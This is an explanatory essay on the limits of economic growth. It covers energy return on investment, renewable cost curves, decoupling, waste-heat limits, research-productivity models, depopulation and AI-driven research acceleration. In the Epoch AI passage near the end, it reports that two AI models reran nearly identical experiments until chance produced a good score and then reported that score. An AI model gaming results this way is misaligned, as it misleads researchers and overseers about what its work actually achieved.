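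That result is weaker than many newspaper reports suggested. A collapse scenario and a technological-rescue scenario fit the data about equally well because they follow nearly the same path until around the present. The data support the part of the model in which everything grows, and many models without a collapse would also reproduce that growth.

*Recalibration of Limits to Growth* (Arjuna Nebel and co-authors, 2023) went further by searching for the World3 parameter values that best fit the historical data and running the model forward with them. The model still overshot and collapsed in the coming decade, with most of the peaks somewhat higher and a few years later than in the original. But the recalibration did not change the model's structure, including the rule that takes capital away from industry as the resource stock runs down.

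Investment data allow a more direct check of that rule. Companies and governments invested about $1.1 trillion in fossil fuel supply in 2025, according to the IEA's *World Energy Investment* (2025). That is around 4% of all investment in the world. If depletion were depriving industry of capital, that share should be high and rising steeply. So far the share seems to be on the early, harmless part of the curve, although this could change faster than investors expect.

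### A bet on five metals

In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich accepted a bet from the economist Julian Simon on the price of raw materials. Ehrlich expected population growth to make them scarce, while Simon expected human ingenuity to make them cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. Simon would pay the difference if the five cost more in 1990 after inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less. World population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, but all five metals became cheaper after inflation, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

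The bet is good evidence that population growth need not quickly make materials more expensive, but poor evidence about any longer trend. Prices fell partly for reasons unrelated to ingenuity. An international cartel that had propped up the price of tin collapsed in 1985, and the world economy had grown slowly in the early 1980s. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or Skill?*, replayed the bet over every ten-year period since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won a little over 60% of them.

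Metals also differ from fuels. People can recycle copper after using it, but they can't reuse oil after burning it. A fuel's price also leaves out most of the harm from its carbon dioxide, so people might have to stop burning oil even if it stayed cheap for centuries.

### The energy cost of energy

Some pessimists think the danger comes well before the last barrel, when getting energy starts to use up too much energy. Energy return on investment, or EROI, is the energy a source delivers divided by the energy people spend to obtain it. The share left over for everything else is

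$$1 - \frac{1}{\text{EROI}}.$$

| EROI | Share left for the rest of society | Energy to produce for every 100 units left over |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 102 |
| 20 | 95% | 105 |
| 10 | 90% | 111 |
| 5 | 80% | 125 |
| 2 | 50% | 200 |
| 1.5 | 33% | 300 |

A fall in energy return on investment (the energy produced per unit of energy used to produce it) from 50 to 10 barely matters, but a fall from 5 to 1.5 would more than double the energy that industry has to produce to deliver the same net energy. This is called the net energy cliff.

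For years, the standard comparison put renewables fairly near the point where the share of energy left after production drops steeply, and fossil fuels far from it. Eos, an Earth science magazine, reports that fossil fuels returned 30 or more units of energy for each unit invested, and renewables 5 or 10. The energy economist Paul Brockway told the magazine that this compared "apples and pears". Researchers measured oil at the wellhead, before refining and delivery, but solar and wind power as finished electricity.

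Brockway, Owen and Brand-Correa (2019), in *Estimation of global final-stage energy-return-on-investment for fossil fuels*, measured the energy return on fossil fuels at the point where customers buy them, as petrol, gas or electricity. This lowered the measured return from about 30 to about 6. Aramendia, Brockway and colleagues (2024), in *Estimation of useful-stage energy returns on investment for fossil fuels*, used a longer data series and got 8.5 for 2020 at the same stage. They also estimated the return after losses in engines and boilers. Only 41% of the delivered energy becomes useful, so the return drops to about 3.5.

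Aramendia and colleagues next calculate the energy return on investment (EROI) that renewable electricity needs to match fossil fuels. One unit of energy invested in fossil fuels yields 3.5 units of useful energy. Subtracting the 0.41 units of useful energy that the invested energy could have provided leaves about 3.1. Electricity loses much less energy on the way to the user, and their figures imply that about 86% of it does useful work. A renewable source with an EROI of 4.6 therefore leaves $(4.6 - 1) \times 0.86$, which is also about 3.1. Even the lowest published estimates they collected for wind and solar power are above 4.6, and they report that the conclusion still holds after accounting for storage and wasted surplus power.

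The energy return that renewable electricity needs to beat fossil fuels depends on the use. In road transport it is only 2.4, because petrol engines waste so much energy. For low-temperature heat, such as warming a house, it is 14.3, because a gas boiler loses little. The heating figure seems to be based on a unit of electricity giving about one unit of heat. A heat pump, which moves heat in from outdoors, typically gives three, and would cut the required return to between 5 and 6.

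The study omits the energy used to build oil platforms and refineries, which favors fossil fuels, but its estimates for renewables probably also miss some energy used by distant suppliers. Aramendia and colleagues cite work in which a fuller count raised the energy input by 13% to 33%. That would lower an EROI of 10 to 7.5 at worst, still well above 4.6.

Nate Hagens, who hosts the podcast *The Great Simplification*, denies that renewables now give better energy returns than fossil fuels. Ahmed, in *The Fossil Fuel Energy Cliff and the Great Oversimplification*, accuses Hagens of ignoring the best recent research. The newer studies seem to have the fairer method. Still, a solar park needs nearly all of its energy input before it produces anything, while a gas plant needs most of its input as it runs. If a panel takes a year to generate as much energy as went into it, and the number of panels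 grows by a quarter each year, about a quarter of their output goes into making more panels. A very fast transition would therefore leave somewhat less energy for other purposes while it lasted.

### Cheap panels and slow transitions

Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries have become cheaper in a regular way. Each time the total number ever made doubles, the cost falls by a roughly constant percentage:

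$$c = c_0\left(\frac{X}{X_0}\right)^{-b},$$

where $X$ is cumulative production and $b$ is about 0.32 for solar panels, which means a fall of 20% per doubling. Electricity from new large solar parks cost about 90% less in 2023 than in 2010, and power from new onshore wind farms about 70% less, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency. Battery packs fell by a similar proportion to solar. Touriño Jacobo (2026), in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*, reports that the IEA expects 3.6 terawatts of new solar capacity between 2026 and 2031. That would more than double the capacity now installed, so if the rule holds, panels will get at least another fifth cheaper.

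Rupert Way and co-authors (2022) applied such rules to the whole energy system in *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* and concluded that a fast transition would probably save trillions of dollars compared with continued reliance on fossil fuels, even without counting climate damage. Fossil fuels show no comparable trend, since the inflation-adjusted price of oil has risen and fallen for more than a century without a lasting decline.

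Vaclav Smil, who has written dozens of books on energy, is the most careful sceptic. He notes that earlier fuels took generations to spread. Coal supplied 5% of the world's energy in about 1840 and half in about 1900. Oil took 60 years to go from 5% to 40%, and natural gas took as long to go from 5% to 25%. None of them replaced the older fuel in absolute terms, since the world kept burning more coal as it turned to oil. According to the IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*, the world used record amounts of oil, gas and coal in 2024, while renewable deployment set a record for the 23rd year in a row.

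The three historical cases are a small sample, and in each one the new fuel spread mostly because it was convenient, without a policy to retire the old one. Individual countries have moved much faster. France raised nuclear power's share of its electricity from about 8% in 1974 to about 75% in 1990. Around one in four new cars sold worldwide in 2025 were electric, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*. But wind and solar will probably need sustained policy support to keep up their recent growth, according to Resources for the Future's *Global Energy Outlook 2026*.

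By a rough calculation, replacing fossil fuels with clean electricity would take a fivefold increase in renewable and nuclear output. The world uses about 19 terawatts of primary energy and wastes two-thirds, leaving a little over 6 terawatts of useful energy. Supplying all of that as electricity, with losses of 15%, would require an average output of about 7.4 terawatts. Power stations now produce 3.5, of which about 1.5 comes from renewables and nuclear power. Renewable output is growing by 8% this year, according to Gas Outlook's *Renewables surpass coal in global power sector* (2026). If both grew at that rate, meeting demand would take 21 years, or 26 if demand for useful energy rose by 1.5% a year. Growth of 8% would be hard to sustain for so long, and the calculation leaves out storage and other losses, but a transition within about half a century looks plausible.

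Smil's other objection is that electricity cannot easily replace fossil fuels in some uses. In *How the World Really Works* (2022) he names cement, steel, plastics and ammonia (for fertiliser) as the pillars of modern civilisation, and estimates that making them takes about 17% of the world's primary energy and produces a quarter of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. In a blast furnace, coal both heats the ore and provides the carbon that removes its oxygen. Cement kilns release carbon dioxide from limestone, whatever heats them. Batteries store only about a fortieth as much energy per kilogram as jet fuel, so they cannot power long flights. Grist also cites jets, cargo ships and many motor vehicles as reasons why cleaner electricity has not yet caused a sustained fall in fossil fuel use.

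Chemists know how to do most of these things without fossil fuels. Hydrogen made by splitting water with electricity can remove the oxygen from iron ore, and it can also be used to make ammonia. Making a tonne of steel this way takes about 3.5 megawatt-hours of electricity, so producing all the steel the world now makes from ore would take about a sixth of the world's present electricity. Ammonia would need another 6% or so. These processes cost more, but raw materials are a small part of the cost of most finished products. A typical car contains about 900 kilograms of steel, so if steel went from $700 to $1,050 a tonne, the car would cost about $300 more, or around 1%. But fuel is a large part of the cost of a plane ticket, so long flights might become a good deal more expensive.

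### What the *World Energy Outlook 2026* projects

The IEA published its yearly *World Energy Outlook* in November, during the Hormuz crisis. Simon Evans (2026) explains its scenarios in *IEA: ‘Largest energy shock in history’ is ‘turbocharging’ electrification*, written for the climate news site Carbon Brief. The current policies scenario counts only measures already in force or in law. The stated policies scenario adds policies that governments have firmly developed but not yet enacted. The net zero scenario describes what would have to happen to meet a target of 1.5°C of warming in 2100.

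The IEA also added two cases about the crisis. One includes responses that governments are considering but have not formally proposed, and the other examines whether the world could manage without shipping through the strait, according to World Nuclear News' *Energy crisis reinforces comeback of nuclear power, says IEA* (2026). The agency's head, Fatih Birol, says that none of the scenarios is a forecast. Each shows what would follow from an assumed set of policies, and the IEA assigns no probability to any of them.

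According to Evans, carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025, and renewables are on course to become the largest source of energy in the early 2040s. Evans (2026) adds in a thread that renewables are on course to lead even in primary energy, a measure that overstates the contribution of fossil fuels. Electricity approaches 30% of the energy that consumers buy by 2035 in all three main scenarios, according to Headwaters Wire's *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (2026). Nuclear capacity roughly doubles under current or stated policies, from 420 gigawatts in 2024 to between 825 and 886 in 2050.

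Emissions may not have peaked. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) projects that emissions from fossil fuels and cement will fall by about 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. The fall is small, and a war caused much of it. Emissions also fell in 2009 and 2020, then rose to new records. Based on earlier editions of the *Outlook*, Carbon Brief suggested in 2018 that coal use might have peaked and in 2023 that emissions could peak that year, but both kept rising. Total carbon dioxide emissions, which include those from clearing land, are still rising, according to Euronews' *Fossil fuel emissions to dip in 2026* (2026).

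Trends in individual energy sources are better evidence than the total. Renewables and nuclear power met nearly 60% of the growth in world energy demand in 2025. *Renewables top global energy growth for first time in 2025* (Aris, 2026) reports that renewables added more supply than coal, oil or gas, for the first time this century outside a recession. If that continues, growth in clean energy will soon exceed growth in demand, and fossil fuel use must then fall. But fossil fuel use could continue long after it peaks. *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels* (Beer, 2026) points out that four of the IEA's five scenarios and cases show only gradual reductions in fossil fuel demand. *IEA scenarios see no oil demand peak before 2050* (New Energy World, 2025) reports that in last year's edition, oil demand and emissions did not fall before 2050 under current policies.

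This year's *Outlook* also puts much more weight on useful energy. By the older measures, a successful transition can look like a decline, since a driver who switches from petrol to an electric car running on clean power uses almost two-thirds less primary energy for the same journeys. Measured by useful energy, cooling buildings now takes more than heating them for the first time, and Evans reports that cooling accounts for 40% of the expected growth in useful energy over the next decade.

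### Can GDP grow while energy use and emissions fall?

Economists call it decoupling when GDP grows faster than energy use or emissions. Decoupling is relative if energy use or emissions still rise, and absolute if they fall. Relative decoupling is normal. In 2025, world GDP rose by 3.1% (IEA, *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*) and energy demand rose by 1.3% (IEA, *Global Energy Review 2026*, 2026), so energy use per unit of GDP fell by about 1.7%.

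Emissions have a similar arithmetic. Their growth rate is approximately

$$g_C \approx g_Y + g_{E/Y} + g_{C/E},$$

the growth of GDP plus the change in energy intensity plus the change in the carbon released per unit of energy. The last two are usually negative, and emissions fall when together they outweigh the first.

Helmut Haberl and co-authors (2020) reviewed 835 studies in *A Systematic Review of the Evidence on Decoupling of GDP, Resource Use and GHG Emissions*. Relative decoupling was common for materials and emissions. Absolute decoupling over long periods was rare. Some rich countries had recently achieved it for carbon dioxide, but the decoupling was weaker when emissions from making their imports were included. GDP had decoupled little from useful exergy, which is roughly useful energy adjusted for its quality. Most of the apparent decoupling from primary energy came from wasting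 less of it.

This matters for forecasts because waste can't fall below zero. If two-thirds of primary energy is wasted, eliminating all the waste would triple the useful energy from each unit. At an improvement of 1.7% a year, that would take about 65 years. Later improvements would have to come from doing more with the same heat and motion, for instance by insulating houses or making lighter cars.

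Britain halved the greenhouse gases emitted on its territory between 1990 and 2022 while its economy grew by 79%. Supporters of green growth, the view that rich countries can cut emissions fast enough while their economies expand, see such cases as proof of concept. Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel (2023), who favour degrowth, examined 11 rich countries in *Is Green Growth Happening?*. In all 11, emissions fell between 2013 and 2019 while GDP grew, with imports included. At those rates, however, the countries would take more than 220 years on average to cut emissions by 95%. Hickel and other degrowth authors therefore want rich countries to plan cuts in less necessary production and protect welfare through public services and shorter working hours.

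Both sides accept that emissions have fallen in these countries but disagree about whether the fall can speed up enough. Extrapolating from 2013–2019 assumes it cannot, which seems too pessimistic given how much cheaper solar panels, wind turbines and batteries have become. Advocates of green growth, however, have to assume a rate of decline that no large economy has sustained for decades.

Cutting global emissions by 80% in 25 years requires a fall of 6.2% a year. If GDP grows by 3% a year, emissions per unit of GDP must fall by nearly 9% a year, and with no growth they must still fall by 6.2%. They have recently fallen by about 2% a year. At that rate, emissions would fall by only 40% in 25 years even if growth stopped tomorrow. Robert Pollin, an economist who supports a large programme of green investment, similarly noted in *De-growth vs a Green New Deal* (2018) that a 10% smaller economy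 would by itself emit only about 10% less.

Ending growth would therefore make the task easier, but most of the work would still be replacing fossil fuels. Degrowth might also slow that replacement if it reduced investment. Its supporters dispute this because they would direct investment towards clean energy. There is little evidence on the question. Ivan Savin and Jeroen van den Bergh (2024) reviewed 561 studies of degrowth and judged that almost 90% offered opinions rather than analysis. No country has tried to reduce its output deliberately while protecting its people's welfare, so any forecast of the results is speculative.

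### The heat limit

Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, argued in his blog post *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011) that energy use would have to stop growing within a few centuries even if clean energy completely replaced fossil fuels and got steadily cheaper, because almost all the energy people use ends up as heat.

Murphy assumes growth of 2.3% a year, which multiplies energy use by ten each century. That is close to the record, since a sixfold rise in 75 years is about 2.4% a year. The Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, at a rate that rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If the planet absorbs 122,000 terawatts of sunlight and people add $P$ terawatts of heat, its average surface temperature becomes approximately

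$$T = 288\left(1 + \frac{P}{122{,}000}\right)^{1/4}$$

in kelvins, where 288 kelvins is 15°C, roughly the present average. This assumes that the greenhouse effect stays as it is. The table starts from 20 terawatts today.

| Years from now | Energy use (terawatts) | Warming from waste heat alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.01°C |
| 100 | 200 | 0.1°C |
| 200 | 2,000 | 1.2°C |
| 300 | 20,000 | 11°C |
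| 400 | 200,000 | 79°C |

After about 400 years the oceans would be close to boiling. Halving today's energy use would delay this by only 30 years. Slower growth would delay it more. At 1.3% a year, the rate for 2025, energy use takes 178 years to grow tenfold, and the oceans would reach the same temperatures after about 700 years.

Fusion would not help, because it also releases heat. Solar panels partly avoid this problem because they use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, but their output is limited. Panels that turned 20% of the sunlight on all the world's land into electricity would produce about 5,000 terawatts. Energy use growing 2.3% a year would reach that level in 240 years. People could move industry into space, where its heat would not warm the Earth, though Murphy thinks this is unrealistic.

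Waste heat does limit how much energy people can use on Earth, but it would add less than a tenth of a degree of warming this century, so the limit hardly matters in that time.

### Value without energy

Economists reply that GDP measures the value of things, and that value can rise while energy use stays level. A better medicine or a better film need take no more energy to make than a bad one. Murphy answered in another post, *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist* (2012), along these lines:

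1. Energy use on Earth must level off.
2. If GDP goes on growing, spending on energy becomes a smaller and smaller share of it, and eventually almost nothing.
3. Everyone would still need energy to eat, travel and keep warm, yet a single rich person could afford to buy all of it.
4. Nobody would sell something so essential so cheaply. Its price would rise, its share of GDP would stop falling, and GDP would have to level off too.

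Food is a partial counterexample. Nobody can live without it, yet farming, which once employed most American workers, now makes up only about 1% of American GDP. But food became cheap because farmers learned to produce much more of it per worker. If the food supply had stayed fixed while everything else grew, food would probably have become very expensive.

In the production function from Stern and Kander's work on coal, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and the other numbers used earlier, output in the economy with abundant energy is 1.22. If effective energy never rises again while labour, capital and technology grow without limit, output approaches a ceiling of 100, about 80 times its starting level. If the elasticity is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. So Murphy is right that growth must end if energy is hard to replace and people cannot keep finding ways to get more from it, but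 the end could come long after energy use levels off.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a more general argument in *This Can't Go On* (2021). If the world economy grew by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would be about $3 \times 10^{70}$ times its present size. The galaxy contains fewer than $10^{70}$ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. Even if future experiences were far more valuable than any now available, it is hard to believe that a single atom could support a world economy's worth of them.

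Karnofsky concludes that growth at today's rate must be a brief phase by historical standards and will end in stagnation, collapse, or an explosion of much faster growth followed by a limit. The explosion might come from AI systems that do research in place of people, and it would bring Murphy's limit much closer. If energy use on Earth grew by 30% a year, in 26 years it would reach 20,000 terawatts and cause the 11°C of warming shown in the table.

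## What besides energy decides whether technology keeps improving?

Even with unlimited clean energy, income per head would eventually stop rising if people stopped finding better ways to produce things. Economists who study invention usually start with the number of people doing it. By their reasoning, growth could slow because new ideas are getting harder to find and the world's population will probably begin to shrink this century. Growth could also speed up if artificial intelligence takes over much of the research.

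### Why growth depends on the number of researchers

Any number of people can use an idea at once, which sets ideas apart from most other goods. A firm needs a million computers to equip a million workers, but a programmer has to write the spreadsheet software only once. The economist Paul Romer shared the 2018 Nobel prize for explaining how this affects economic growth. A country that doubles its workers and factories doubles its output using the ideas it already has, so new ideas raise output per person.

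The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, puts this into a small model. Income per head is

$$y = A^{\sigma}(1-s),$$

where $A$ is the stock of ideas, $\sigma$ measures how strongly ideas raise output, and $s$ is the share of people who do research instead of making goods. The stock of ideas grows according to

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}.$$

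The left side is the growth rate of ideas and $R$ is the number of researchers. The exponent $\lambda$ allows for duplication. If it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the number of discoveries. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the stock of ideas grows. The long-run growth rate follows in a few steps.

1. Suppose ideas grow at a constant rate $g_A$. The right side of the equation must then be constant too.
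2. That requires $R^{\lambda}$ to grow exactly as fast as $A^{\beta}$, so $\lambda g_R = \beta g_A$, where $g_R$ is the growth rate of the number of researchers.
3. Ideas therefore grow at $g_A = \lambda g_R/\beta$, and income per head grows at $\sigma$ times that rate.
4. The share of people who do research cannot rise above 100%, so in the long run researchers can multiply only as fast as the population, at a rate $n$.

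The result is

$$g_y = \frac{\lambda\sigma}{\beta}\,n.$$

A larger research force raises incomes, but incomes keep growing at a steady rate only if the research force keeps growing. The equation applies to the whole world, or at least to all the countries doing advanced research taken together, because a country like Luxembourg relies mostly on inventions made elsewhere.

Better education cannot replace growing numbers of people forever, because people can spend only so much of their lives at school. Jones uses the model to break down by source the growth in American GDP per head since the 1950s, which averaged about 2% a year.

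| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| A rising share of people doing research | 0.7 |
| More schooling | 0.5 |
| People in jobs that suit them better, as discrimination fell | 0.3 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |

Only the 0.3 points from population growth could continue indefinitely. The others come from shares and years of schooling that must eventually level off, and the schooling of young Americans has been roughly flat since the 1990s. Jones calls the calculation back-of-the-envelope, and the split between the research share and population depends on assuming that $\lambda\sigma/\beta$ is one third. With other values, it is still true that most of the growth people now regard as normal came from changes that cannot continue forever, though some could last a long time yet.

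### Are ideas getting harder to find?

If $\beta$ were zero, a constant number of researchers would produce constant growth, even without a growing population. Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided the growth rate of productivity by the number of researchers, which they estimated from research spending and the wages of highly educated workers. In the United States, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had stayed level or fallen. Growth per researcher had therefore fallen by a factor of 41, or more than 5% a year. They calculated that the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per head growing at the same rate.

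National figures might mislead if the extra researchers were working on new kinds of product, so Bloom and colleagues also looked at single technologies. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from 1971, but by the end of the period each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as at the start. According to Jones's summary, this implies a $\beta$ of about 0.2 for chips, compared with 6 or 7 for corn and soybean yields and about 3 for the whole economy. With a $\beta$ of 3 and no duplication of research, the number of researchers must grow by 3% a year to keep ideas growing by 1% a year.

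Alexey Guzey and co-authors criticized the national figures in 2021, arguing that total factor productivity is a poor measure of invention because it also falls when a recession idles factories or bad regulation keeps out efficient firms. This is fair, but it does not explain the results for chips and crops, which do not use that measure.

Teresa Fort and co-authors raised a more serious doubt in *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025). They followed American firms over 46 years and examined separately how researchers' work led to patents and how patents led to growth. They found that researchers had become more productive at patenting and that the link between patents and growth was fairly stable, but that the part of firms' growth unrelated to patenting had weakened. If they are right, adding researchers would not fix the slowdown. But a company can file more patents for the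 same amount of invention, so a patent count may miss some of the growing difficulty of invention.

### Were the great inventions a one-time event?

The economic historian Robert Gordon thinks the best ideas were available only once. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water, modern chemistry and the telephone transformed American life in the century after 1870, and that nothing since has matched them. A house, for example, can get indoor plumbing only once. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a jet airliner, but airliners have not become faster since the late 1950s. Total factor productivity grew only about a third as fast after 1970 as it had from 1920 to 1970. Gordon also expected an ageing population and stagnant schooling to hold back growth. He forecast that output per head would rise by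 only 0.8% a year until 2040, but so far it has risen about twice as fast.

The argument holds for plumbing, but a list of past inventions cannot show that no comparable ones will come. Nobody in 1870 could have listed the great inventions of the next century. Mokyr, who explains the Industrial Revolution by useful knowledge, replies that science also produces better instruments, which let people study questions that nobody could study before. Inventions can also take a long time to raise productivity. Electric power stations opened in the early 1880s, but the economic historian Paul David showed in 1990 that American factories did not make their largest productivity gains until the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt them around electric motors. Slow growth around 2010 is therefore weak evidence about the value of computers.

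Romer replies that the supply of possible ideas is practically unlimited. Naudé (2023), in *Melancholy Hues*, quotes his example of recipes made from about 100 chemical elements. Romer says there are more than 94 million recipes with four elements, and more with ten than there have been seconds since the Big Bang. That count treats copper with tin as a different recipe from tin with copper. Without the double counting there are about 17 trillion ten-element recipes, far fewer than the seconds, although counting different proportions and temperatures would bring the total far above the number of seconds again. But most of those mixtures are useless, so the next good one could still become harder to find even though the supply of possible recipes is enormous.

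### A shrinking population

About two-thirds of people live in countries where women have fewer than 2.1 children on average, the number that would keep the population stable. The UN's 2024 projections have the world population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Dean Spears and Michael Geruso, economists at the University of Texas, argue in *After the Spike* (2025) that a long decline will probably follow. They count 26 countries where average lifetime births per woman fell below 1.9, and none later returned to a level that would keep its population stable. If women everywhere averaged 1.6 children, each generation would be about a quarter smaller than the one before. A population of ten billion would fall below five billion after three generations and below one billion after ten.

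Jones worked out what this would do to growth in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). If the population shrinks at a constant rate $\eta$, each year brings fewer researchers than the last, and the total amount of research that people will ever do is finite. The stock of ideas then approaches a ceiling. Solving the equation for ideas gives

$$\frac{A_\infty}{A_0} = \left(1+\frac{\beta g_0}{\lambda\eta}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

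where $g_0$ is today's growth rate of ideas. Jones calls this outcome the empty planet, because living standards stagnate while the population gradually disappears. The table shows the stock of ideas as a multiple of today's if $\beta$ is 3, $\lambda$ is 1 and ideas now grow by 1% a year.

| Number of researchers | After 75 years | After 300 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 3% a year | 2.1 | 20 | no limit |
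| Stays constant | 1.5 | 2.2 | no limit, but ever slower growth |
| Shrinks by 0.5% a year | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

Continued growth in the number of researchers would matter much more this century than the small difference between a constant number and a slowly shrinking one. The number could keep growing for decades after births have fallen if a larger share of people became researchers. The world has a little over one researcher for every thousand people, while South Korea has more than eight. If the world's share rose by 2% a year, it would take about a century to reach South Korea's. Jones also points to the talented people in China and India, and the women everywhere, who never had the chance to become researchers.

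Spears and Geruso do not want governments to push women into having children, and they admit that nobody yet knows how to stabilise a population. They also reject the idea that depopulation will solve climate change, since the population would start falling long after the decades in which countries need to cut emissions. The depopulation forecast is open to doubt because communities with high birth rates, such as some strict religious groups, could make up a growing share of the world if most of their children stay in them. It also assumes that people will go on wanting small families for three centuries, which may not hold.

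### Why a long stagnation might be dangerous

MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that stagnation would be worse than a loss of comfort, because a civilisation could get stuck with dangerous technology before it had invented protection against it. If technology had stopped at its 1920s level, he argues, people would have had no good substitute for fossil fuels, so they would have kept burning them, warmed the planet and eventually run out. A halt in the near future could similarly leave people able to engineer new diseases but unable to stop them. Even a small yearly risk adds up over a thousand years, as in Aschenbrenner and Trammell's model.

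MacAskill thinks stagnation would probably end at some point, because one country with a growing population or an unusual commitment to research would be enough to restart progress. The argument also depends on the next inventions making people safer on balance. Slow overall growth need not mean slow progress on defences, since a government with few researchers can still assign them to vaccines.

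### Growth that speeds up

Over the long run, growth has accelerated. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, described it in 2000 as a series of steady phases separated by sudden jumps. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, every 900 years after farming began, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. But that projection is based on only two jumps, and Hanson guessed the early figures from rough population estimates.

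David Roodman, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, fitted a single curve to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). In simplified form it is

$$\dot Y = aY^{1+B}.$$

If $B$ is above zero, the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger, and output reaches infinity at a definite date. Roodman's median estimate for that date was 2047. Since output cannot be infinite, he took this as a sign that such growth is unstable, and noted that depleting natural resources could cause a collapse instead. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, replied the same year that the ancient data are too poor to distinguish steady acceleration from a few separate phases of the kind Hanson described.

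A similar forecast has just failed. Naudé recalls that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues projected that population growth would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept accelerating. The world had about 8.3 billion people on that day. Until the 1960s, extra output allowed more people to survive, more people produced more ideas, and those ideas raised output again. That loop broke when richer families chose to have fewer children. Growth could accelerate again if people found another way to turn output into researchers.

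### If machines do the research

AI systems could be that other way, because a company can make copies of a program far faster than a country can raise and educate people. Suppose a company has a fixed amount of computing power $C$, and that better software lets it run more AI researchers on the same machines. If $A$ now stands for how efficient the software is, the effective number of researchers is $AC$. Putting that into the equation for ideas gives

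$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = C^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

Progress speeds up if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$ and slows down if it is smaller. With $\lambda$ equal to 1 and the $\beta$ of 0.2 estimated for chips, each doubling of efficiency would make further progress 74% faster. With the $\beta$ of 3 for the whole economy, each doubling would make it 75% slower. Nobody knows the right value for AI software. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho surveyed methods for estimating it and found values on both sides of the threshold.

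In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied how automating research could affect growth across the whole economy. If machines can do all the work of research, extra output can be used to build more machines, which produce more ideas and raise output further, so growth no longer needs a growing population.

A one-time improvement in research raises growth only temporarily. With the aggregate $\beta$ of 3, doubling the world's research effort once would raise the growth of ideas from 1% a year to 2%. Jones calculates that half of that gain would be gone after 14 years, and the stock of ideas would end up only about 26% larger than otherwise. Growth stays high only if the effective number of researchers keeps rising quickly. If AI let that number rise by 30% a year, ideas would eventually grow by about 10% a year.

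### What AI researchers could do in late 2026

AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, now do a good deal of research work inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the tasks its researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing better which tasks to hand over. Performance also varies widely by task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the harder jobs of writing code to run models.

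Success on tasks does not show that the research itself is going faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying whether research had sped up at the AI company Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times its earlier pace. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate falls to 1.4 times if it includes models from other companies, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. The estimate is still the best outside measurement available, and it suggests that AI is already speeding up its own development.

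The research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could do a whole project alone. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe giving two leading models 3,000 hours each on specialised chips to invent a new training method. They compared the results with a method from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. The better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for its slower training. Both models reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a good score, then reported that score. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but still did not match the human method, so the models had trouble carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one.

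These findings are compatible. An agent that does half of a researcher's routine work makes that researcher faster, which is like adding more human researchers once or twice. The feedback loop needs agents that can replace researchers completely, and the agents in this test could not. But the test covered only one kind of invention, and Owen and Bye say the latest models did far better than those of a year earlier would have done. AI has already gone further where a computer can check the answers. In October, OpenAI released a large set of new mathematical results, many with proofs that a computer can verify, but withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

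### What could hold back faster growth

If every step of a process is necessary, the slowest one limits how fast the whole process can go. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of the work on a new drug instantly and the rest takes as long as before. The drug then arrives ten times sooner, but smarter AI cannot speed it up further. For this reason, growth can stay moderate in the model by Aghion and colleagues even if machines take over a rising share of tasks. AI research may be unusually easy to speed up because most of it happens on computers, but AI agents still need chips to run their experiments. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck over the next year.

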